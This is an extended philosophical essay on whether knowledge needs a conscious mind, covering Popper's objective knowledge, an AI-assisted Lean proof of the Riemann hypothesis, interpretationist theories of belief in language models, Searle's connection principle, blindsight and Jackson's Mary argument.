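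This is a problem only for someone who wants objective knowledge to be wholly independent of minds. Popper calls world 3 a product of minds, and says in the lecture that maps and plans are "valueless for those who cannot read them." He also thinks that a theory can change the physical world only after a mind has grasped it. He claims that the content, once produced, exists whether or not anyone is thinking about it. Haack (2019), in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, objects that leaving the knowing subject out of epistemology still distorts it, and draws on Michael Polanyi's work to put the subject back.

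Genes don't depend on past readers in this way. They need a cell, but the cell can use them without anyone having agreed on a code. The DNA in a frozen mammoth does nothing now, and whether it still contains knowledge by Deutsch's definition depends on whether we count a laboratory that could put it into a living cell as part of its suitable environment. As with Flint's sunken chart, we have to decide which hypothetical recoveries to allow.

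### A proof that a computer checked

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish it. According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), computer checks also confirmed a version of 76,000 lines. At the same pace, a person could read that version in less than a month, though not necessarily understand it.

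The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separately written programs had checked the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that another program checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

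One part of the certification required human interpretation. A checker can establish that the code proves a formal statement, but not that the statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If somebody had defined a term wrongly, the computer could have accepted a correct proof of a different theorem. Experts in Lean and number theory had therefore vetted the statement, which is far shorter than the proof.

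Suppose a mathematician has read the certification but none of the proof. The mathematician believes that the hypothesis is true, and isn't right by luck, since the checkers would almost certainly have rejected a proof with a bad step. That seems enough to know that the hypothesis is true. Most people who know that Fermat's last theorem is true haven't read its proof either.

The difference is that some mathematicians have followed the whole proof of Fermat's last theorem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised this issue in 1979 with the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to check a long list of cases. He argued that mathematicians who accepted it were relying partly on an experiment, as physicists do. Such knowledge is less certain than knowledge from a short proof that one can check alone, but people also make mistakes in long proofs, and several independent checking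 programs are probably more reliable than several tired readers.

Someone can use a theorem without understanding why it is true. In 1976, Gary Miller published a test for whether a number n is prime. In a later version, a computer does a quick calculation with n and each whole number up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. If n passes them all, it is prime, provided that a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the original hypothesis, but Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed Alpöge's proof of the generalized form. A programmer can therefore drop the proviso without having read any of the proof.

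Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is different from knowing why, and it isn't clear that anyone knows why yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas. Claude may be a better candidate for knowing why than the proof checkers, which only confirm that each step follows the rules, but whether Claude knows anything depends on whether it has beliefs.

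Popper could say that the file contains objective knowledge regardless of who has read it. But he also suggests treating a theory's content as the set of all its logical consequences. In that case, the Riemann hypothesis was already part of the content of the axioms it follows from. Sutherland found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which predate the proof. It would be strange to say that we had objective knowledge of the answer while mathematicians were still looking for it. Popper could reply that arguments belong to world 3 too, and that this argument was new.

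If the file had stayed on a forgotten disk, most people would say that nobody knew the hypothesis was true. They could still accept that the disk contained a proof, and that anyone who ran a checker on it could have come to know it.

### Explaining a result on video

Some mathematicians and computer scientists already treat understanding a result as a separate achievement from having a correct proof of it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for its 2027 meeting because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee worried that people who solved problems this way would give talks and be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

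Each submission therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties in the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require a human author to present. Reviewers don't have to watch the video and still judge mainly the paper, but they may reject it for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. So STOC could reject a correct proof of an important theorem because its authors can't explain it.

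The rule leaves open whether authors who can't explain a theorem know that it is true. The committee also had practical aims, such as limiting the number of submissions and making the conference a useful place to meet. A video isn't conclusive evidence of understanding either, since an author could memorize an AI-written script, and reviewers can't ask questions during a recording. Live questions would be a better test, for much the same reason that Floridi wants a knower to be able to answer "how come?"

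### How much depends on the word?

Much of the disagreement is about terminology. People on both sides can accept that a table of logarithms contains correct figures nobody has read, and that genes persist because of their effects. If Popper had written about "recorded theories" and Deutsch about "self-preserving information", fewer philosophers would have objected. Popper's objective knowledge can be false, and some of Deutsch's seems to be neither true nor false, so neither concept is a direct alternative to knowledge as true belief that isn't a matter of luck.

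There is still disagreement about what information can do without a mind. Popper thought that theories and plans affect the physical world only when somebody understands them. But genes build bodies without anybody understanding them, and an automated workshop could make barbed hooks from a stored design that no living person had studied. Popper would point out that people built the workshop, but they needn't have understood that particular design.

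It is also unclear what gives a record its content when nobody can read it, and the answer may depend on the subject. If everyone forgot Lean, someone who found the 17 million lines could probably work out much of the mathematics from the relations among the symbols, as Haugeland did with his strings of arithmetic. They might take the symbols to stand for different objects, but this would matter little, because a theorem is true of any objects related in the same way. The rongorongo tablets are harder, because if one of them names a particular ruler, we can't tell which one from the pattern of the signs.

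## Does knowledge need a conscious interpreter?

If one of the rongorongo signs names a particular ruler, it does so because the carvers used it to name him, and they could do that because they already had thoughts about him. But a thought is presumably a brain state, so what makes that state about the ruler? If it too means something only because an interpreter takes it to, then the interpreter needs another state that is about the ruler, and that state needs an interpreter as well. However many interpreters we add, we never reach a state that means something on its own.

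The regress comes from combining three claims:

- Some states mean something.
- A state means something only if an interpreter takes it to.
- Taking a state to mean something requires another state that already has a meaning.

If the number of interpreters is finite, these claims can't all be true. Having two people interpret each other doesn't help, because neither can start until the other has. So the regress is a problem for anyone who thinks all meaning comes from interpretation, including people who think only minds can interpret.

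Searle gives up the second claim for thoughts. He thinks the thought that it is raining has original intentionality. Lerchner stops at much the same place, with a mapmaker whose concepts come from experience. Stopping there ends the regress at once, but it doesn't explain how a thought can be about rain. Showing that consciousness is necessary would also take a further argument. Millikan also thinks that some brain states are about things without anyone interpreting them, and she explains this by natural selection.

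Dennett rejects the third claim. In the 1970s he argued that we can explain understanding by putting little people, or homunculi, in the head, as long as each is stupider than the whole they make up. A homunculus that has to understand as much as we do explains nothing. For example, we could divide the guard's task of reading "open" on the sensor's display among parts that recognize words, parts that recognize letters and parts that recognize lines. To find a line, a part only has to compare the brightness of neighbouring points, and a few connected cells can do that without understanding anything.

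Searle objected that even the stupidest homunculi in a computational theory handle 0s and 1s, which exist only for an interpreter. The logic gate suggests an answer, since it responds to voltages whatever anyone calls them. A more serious gap is that these parts explain how the guard tells "open" from "shut", but not how either word comes to be about a door. The man in the Chinese room can also tell Chinese characters apart without understanding them. Dennett's method shows that interpreting could consist of steps that need no interpreter, but a physical account of aboutness is still needed to explain how those steps relate to the door.

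### Signs without minds

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made interpretation part of the definition of a sign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, he thought that a sign signifies something only if it has both an object and an interpretant, which is the understanding that the sign produces. If a molehill on a lawn is the sign, its object is the mole, and its interpretant might be the gardener's thought that there are moles about.

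In the 1860s, Peirce held that every interpretant is itself a sign of the same object, so it needs an interpretant of its own. He also held that every sign interprets an earlier one, which makes the chain endless in both directions. Peirce accepted this because he denied that any thought could arise without an earlier thought of the same object. But an endless chain doesn't obviously explain meaning, since every thought in it depends on another that needs explaining just as much. By 1903, he had dropped the claim that an infinite series comes before each sign, so the gardener's series can start with the molehill.

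Peirce didn't think that the interpretant had to be in a mind. In a 1908 letter he defined a sign partly by its "effect upon a person", but he called the words "upon a person" "a sop to Cerberus", added because he despaired of getting his broader idea across. *Signs Becoming Signs* quotes a passage in which he finds thought "in the work of bees, of crystals". In another passage, which appears in *Sign Relations • Anthesis* (2020), he says that a sunflower would be a sign of the sun if its turning towards the sun were enough to make it produce another sunflower that turned in the same way, with the same power to produce more. Ordinary sunflowers don't meet this condition, because their turning doesn't make their offspring turn.

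If effects outside minds can be interpretants, then the claim that meaning needs interpretation is much weaker than it sounds, and Dretske could accept it. When a bird's brain state makes the bird avoid an orange butterfly, the avoidance is an effect that depends on the state's link with such butterflies. The disagreement is then about which effects are enough for belief.

### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

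Interpretationists try to answer this by looking at behaviour as a whole. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, quote Chalmers's definition, which says that a system believes something if we can use a suitable scheme to interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Roughly, this means that crediting the system with the belief helps explain and predict what it does.

Donald Davidson developed one version by imagining an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. They utter a certain sentence when it rains. To translate it as "It's raining", the interpreter has to assume that they believe it is raining, but the best evidence of their beliefs is what they say. Davidson proposed working out translations and beliefs together, choosing those that make the speakers mostly right and mostly consistent. He thought a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there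 is to know about what people mean and believe. He also thought only creatures with language have beliefs, which excludes dogs.

Dennett's version doesn't exclude them. He called his method the intentional stance, and DeVita quotes his instructions for it in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* We treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. In one of Dennett's examples, we overhear a woman on the telephone asking her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, to buy some wine. We can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who predicted everything from physics would need an enormous calculation to get the same result, and would be amazed at how easily we did it.

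Interpretationists normally require only that an interpretation of the husband would work, not that anyone has made one. Similarly, a mountain can be climbable even if nobody has ever seen it. If his beliefs did depend on somebody else's interpretation, the regress would start again, because the interpreter needs beliefs too. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett as calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though he adds that one can detect it only by using a certain strategy of prediction.

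Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives an objective criterion for patterns. A pattern exists in some data if there is a shorter way to describe them than listing them item by item. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work on about half of 1,000 days, at random. A record of this takes 1,000 bits, one for each day. But if she takes it whenever the forecast is for rain, with 20 exceptions, anyone who has the forecasts needs only this rule and a list of the exceptions, which takes about 140 bits, to reconstruct the record. The record would have this pattern even if nobody ever read it.

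A simple machine that handed out umbrellas on rainy days would produce the same record, and we wouldn't credit it with beliefs. Attributing beliefs becomes useful when it helps us predict many different actions. If the woman thinks it will rain, she may also bring in the washing and cancel a picnic. Once she has bought a good raincoat, she may leave the umbrella at home.

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. The centre of gravity of a ring doughnut is in the hole, but it still helps us predict when the doughnut will tip over. Dennett was amused that some critics of the comparison objected that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, while others objected that they are obviously real.

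He accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person's behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be nothing further to determine which is right. Similarly, an observer of the three-level voltage device could choose between AND and OR but couldn't make just any description fit. This result is acceptable for vague beliefs, but harder to accept for a person's belief that they are in pain, which doesn't seem to depend on which pattern somebody else finds useful.

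Another objection is that a system could fit the pattern for the wrong reasons. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. It would be as easy to interpret as a person, but it would only look up its answers. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism and versions that add further conditions. A condition on how the system produces its behaviour would exclude Block's machine, but it would also mean that being interpretable isn't enough for belief.

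### What does ChatGPT want?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to a chatbot in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* As Berger and Dung explain, Goldstein and Lederman ask whether a theory that attributes beliefs and desires to the system combines accuracy, precision and tractability better than rival theories do.

We can see why they need all three by comparing predictions of what ChatGPT will do when a user pastes in a faulty program. A full calculation of the network's next tokens would be accurate and precise, but no person could carry it out. The prediction that ChatGPT will write some English is accurate and easy to make, but leaves out nearly everything of interest. If we suppose instead that ChatGPT wants to help and believes the fault is in line 12, we can predict that it will suggest changing line 12 and will drop the suggestion if the user shows that the line works.

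Goldstein and Lederman regard such beliefs as real, not just a manner of speaking. Goldstein compares them with tectonic plates, which geologists accept because plates are part of the best theory of their evidence. On this view, a system can have beliefs without containing structured sentences, as long as those beliefs are part of the best theory of its behaviour. Goldstein and Lederman also treat each conversation as a separate agent, so a model doesn't need a single set of beliefs for all its users.

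DeVita thinks interpretationists credit machines with too much. We can say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, or that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to find dust, but this may give a false picture of what goes on inside them. DeVita prefers to describe such systems in a neutral vocabulary of information states. This objection is somewhat persuasive for the vacuum cleaner, because we can predict its behaviour about as well from a short list of rules. It is less persuasive for Deep Blue. We can accurately describe Deep Blue as processing data, but we can also accurately describe a human player as a mass of firing neurons, and the player still knows how to play chess.

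It is also hard to decide whether the beliefs belong to the model or to a character it is playing. Berger and Dung mention a GPT model that described its heart racing and its palms sweating at the thought of public speaking. It has no heart or palms, so it was apparently playing a character. They also cite Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that a pattern of activity that seemed to separate true claims from false ones changed with the character the model was playing. If all the model's candidate beliefs change like this, they may belong to the characters and not to the model. But Berger and Dung point out that if a model behaves like one character nearly all the time, it is harder to say why it is only playing that character. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider what models are disposed to do as well as what they represent. This seems right, since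 we can't learn what an actor believes from the lines alone.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism doesn't require a believer to be conscious. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that most theories of belief don't require this either. The main exception is the view that believing something includes being disposed to have certain experiences, such as a feeling of surprise on finding that one was wrong.

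### The case for consciousness

Searle thought that all these theories leave out something essential. According to his connection principle, which he defended in 1990, a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every belief or desire represents its object in a particular way, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same substance.
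2. No facts about neurons or behaviour determine this shape, because they fit more than one way of describing what the person wants.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists only of neural activity.
4. An unconscious state can therefore have an aspectual shape only because it is able to cause a conscious thought that has one.

If this is right, and knowledge requires belief, only something capable of consciousness can know anything. It would also follow that much of what cognitive scientists study isn't mental. For example, the brain may work out an object's distance by steps nobody could ever become aware of, and Searle would count those steps as physiology without meaning.

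The second step is doubtful. A thirsty person who has never heard of H₂O will ignore a bottle labelled only "H₂O", but will pick it up after learning that it contains water. If we consider everything a person would do in such cases, behaviour can distinguish the two desires. Searle could reply that an interpreter might always find another description that fits. He would then need to show that conscious thoughts don't have the same problem, not just that they seem definite to the people who have them.

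Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects to the fourth step. If consciousness is what gives a state its aspectual shape, then a state doesn't have that shape now merely because it could become conscious. Searle compared unconscious beliefs to bottled poison, which is poisonous even when it isn't harming anyone. But the poison has a chemical structure that explains what it would do. An unconscious belief presumably has a structure that explains which thoughts it would cause, and that structure might be enough to give it content.

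Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, think that Searle's only real argument is that he can't think of anything besides consciousness that would separate original intentionality from a fake. This is a little harsh, since the argument about water does give a reason. But teleosemantics and Dretske's theory try to distinguish the two in other ways, and the unsolved problems with these theories don't show that consciousness makes the difference.

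Other philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, hold that the most basic kind of aboutness, which they call phenomenal intentionality, comes from experience itself. If you see a red ball on a table, your experience presents something red and round in front of you. A photograph of the ball needs a viewer to interpret it, but the experience doesn't need a second viewer inside your head. Supporters also point out that we seem to know directly that we are thinking about a rabbit rather than a collection of rabbit parts, and that this difference is hard to explain with a causal theory.

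This is a more attractive way to stop the regress than just calling thoughts meaningful, because it specifies what is supposed to make them meaningful. It still has trouble with ordinary beliefs. Ten minutes ago you believed that Paris is in France, though you probably weren't experiencing anything to do with Paris. Supporters can say that such beliefs get their content from the conscious thoughts they would produce, but then Schröder's objection applies again.

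Putnam's speaker who can't tell elms from beeches raises another problem. The speaker may have exactly the same kind of experience when thinking about either tree, yet the word "beech" refers only to beeches. Experience alone therefore can't settle what every thought refers to. Many supporters accept this and say that causal links help settle it. They then have to explain why those links could never be enough in something without experience.

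### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision can respond to things they say they can't see. Psychologists call this blindsight. One patient, known as GY, lost most of this area on the left side in a childhood accident, which left him blind in most of the right half of his visual field. He reports seeing nothing there, though he has a vague feeling that something has happened when an object moves fast or stands out sharply.

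In *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (2007), Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked GY 200 times whether a faint striped pattern was present in his blind field. He answered correctly about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If he made both kinds of mistake equally often and the pattern was there half the time, each answer carried about 0.12 bits of information about it. After each answer, he bet either a small or a large sum that he was right. With a 70% chance of winning, he would gain 0.4 times his stake on average (0.7 − 0.3), so he should always have bet the large sum. But he did so after only 48% of his correct answers, so he was using information about the pattern without being able to tell when he had it.

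GY arguably didn't know whether the pattern was there, since he was wrong three times in ten, more often than the guard's sensor. But patients with blindsight have done much better on easier tasks, so we can ask whether someone who is right 99 times in 100, and still claims to be guessing, knows the answer. They do if knowledge is just a reliable response to the facts, but it's less clear if knowledge requires belief, because someone who answers only when an experimenter insists may not believe the answer.

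The philosopher Colin Radford described a similar case in 1966. A man who thinks he never learned any English history gives several correct dates. He takes them to be guesses, but he did once learn them. Radford said that the man knows the dates without believing them. Many people would agree, but fewer would say the same about a patient with blindsight, perhaps because the patient can't use the answer until somebody asks for it.

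Block imagined a patient without this limitation, who has trained himself to guess without being prompted. The thought that there is an X in his blind field just comes to him, as the answer to a sum might. He has no visual experience of the X, but he trusts the thought and acts on it. If such thoughts were nearly always right, it would be hard to deny that he knew about the X. The case is imaginary, but it suggests that real patients lack knowledge because they can't use the information, not because they lack the experience.

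Searle can accept all of this. He thought that an injury might keep a state from being conscious even though it is the kind of state that can be. Block's patient is also conscious of his thoughts, though he doesn't experience the X. So blindsight is evidence that someone can get information through the eyes without a visual experience, but not that something with no experiences at all could know anything.

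Even the first of these conclusions is open to question. In *Blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that patients do have faint, strange experiences, but say they see nothing because they are cautious about calling those experiences seeing. Caution might also explain some of GY's small bets.

### Understanding without experience

Block distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of the mind at once, such as those used for reasoning, speaking and acting. GY mostly lacked both for the striped pattern, so his case can't show which of them knowledge needs.

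In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) relies on this distinction to argue that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they depend on access consciousness, which current AI models can have. Masley doesn't claim that the models have experiences. Masley argues against the picture of the mind as a cinema in which a little version of ourselves watches everything that happens. This picture, which Dennett called the Cartesian theatre, leads back to the regress because the little viewer would have to understand the film.

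Masley compares "think" with "lift". Only people and animals lifted things until there were machines for it, but nobody now objects that a forklift doesn't really lift. This shows that a word once applied only to living things can come to apply to machines. It doesn't show that "understand" is such a word, since lifting plainly means moving something upwards, while people disagree about what understanding is. Someone who agrees with Harnad that experience is part of meaning will say that Masley has described only the part of understanding that a machine can share.

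Still, if the missing part makes no difference to what a system can infer, explain or correct, it is hard to see why knowledge should depend on it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly treats knowledge, beliefs and desires as relatively undemanding things to attribute to language models, but recommends greater caution about phenomenal consciousness.

### What Mary learns

There may be one kind of knowledge that nobody can have without the right experience. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studied the world through a black-and-white screen. She knows everything physical about colour vision, including which wavelengths reach the eye from the sky and how the brain then produces the words "The sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's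 *Qualia* sets out the argument:

1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
2. There is some information about human colour vision that she doesn't have.
3. Therefore, not all information is physical information.

The second premise seems right to many people because Mary apparently learns what it is like to see red. The philosopher David Lewis replied that she gains abilities, not information. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognize it by sight. This is know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and a physics book could be complete without teaching its readers to ride one.

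But someone can know what a colour is like without having these abilities. People can distinguish very similar shades that they can't remember a minute later. While Mary is looking at one exact shade, she seems to know what it is like, even if she won't be able to recognize it afterwards. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* reverses Lewis's order of explanation, arguing that Mary must know what red is like before she can gain the abilities.

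Earl Conee proposed that Mary gains acquaintance, which is neither an ability nor knowledge of a fact. Someone who has never been to a city can know many facts about it and still not know the city. Similarly, Mary knew the facts about seeing red and has now become familiar with the experience itself. This proposal fits the case where she has seen a shade but can't remember it. A critic can answer that having the experience also seems to teach her a fact about it, that seeing red is like this.

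Many physicalists accept that Mary learns this but deny that it is a new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice. He knows that a man called John is in Amsterdam, but has forgotten that he is John. When he works out where he is, he gains new knowledge of a fact he already knew in another way. Similarly, Mary might come to know a physical fact she already knew through a new concept of red, called a phenomenal concept, which she could get only by seeing red.

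Martine Nida-Rümelin separates getting the concept from using it. Her character Marianna leaves the black-and-white room for one with coloured furniture and abstract paintings, but no view of the sky. She now knows what several colours look like to her, but not which of them other people see when they look at a clear sky. She might even guess red. She learns the answer in terms of her new concepts only when she sees the sky.

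The phenomenal-concept reply explains why Mary's discovery surprises her even if physicalism is true. It must also explain in physical terms why seeing red gives her a concept that no amount of study could. A physicalist can say that the concept uses the same brain state that seeing red produces, much as quoting a word requires producing it. Philosophers still dispute whether this captures everything she learns.

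Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and became a physicalist. In 1982 he had thought the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects. If so, the redness of Mary's experience wouldn't cause her to gasp or say she has learned something, so her reaction wouldn't be evidence of that redness. He came to think that seeing red represents the world as a certain way, and that the impression of learning a non-physical fact is an illusion.

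Throughout this debate, "information" means facts that somebody could learn, not bits or correlations. Suppose that half the tomatoes in a shop are red and half are green. In her room, Mary could get 1 bit about a particular tomato from an instrument that prints the name of its colour. She would also get 1 bit if she instead looked at the tomato after her release. So whatever she gains from seeing red isn't an extra bit about the tomato. Jackson's original conclusion, even if true, wouldn't show that the link between a tree's rings and its age is non-physical.

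The argument also assumes that Mary can know every physical fact about seeing red before she has seen it, so it can't show that all knowledge of colour vision depends on experiencing colour. It also can't show that something with no experiences could know those facts, because Mary is conscious all along and understands her textbooks. At most, it supports the claim that knowing what an experience is like requires having had that experience or a similar one.
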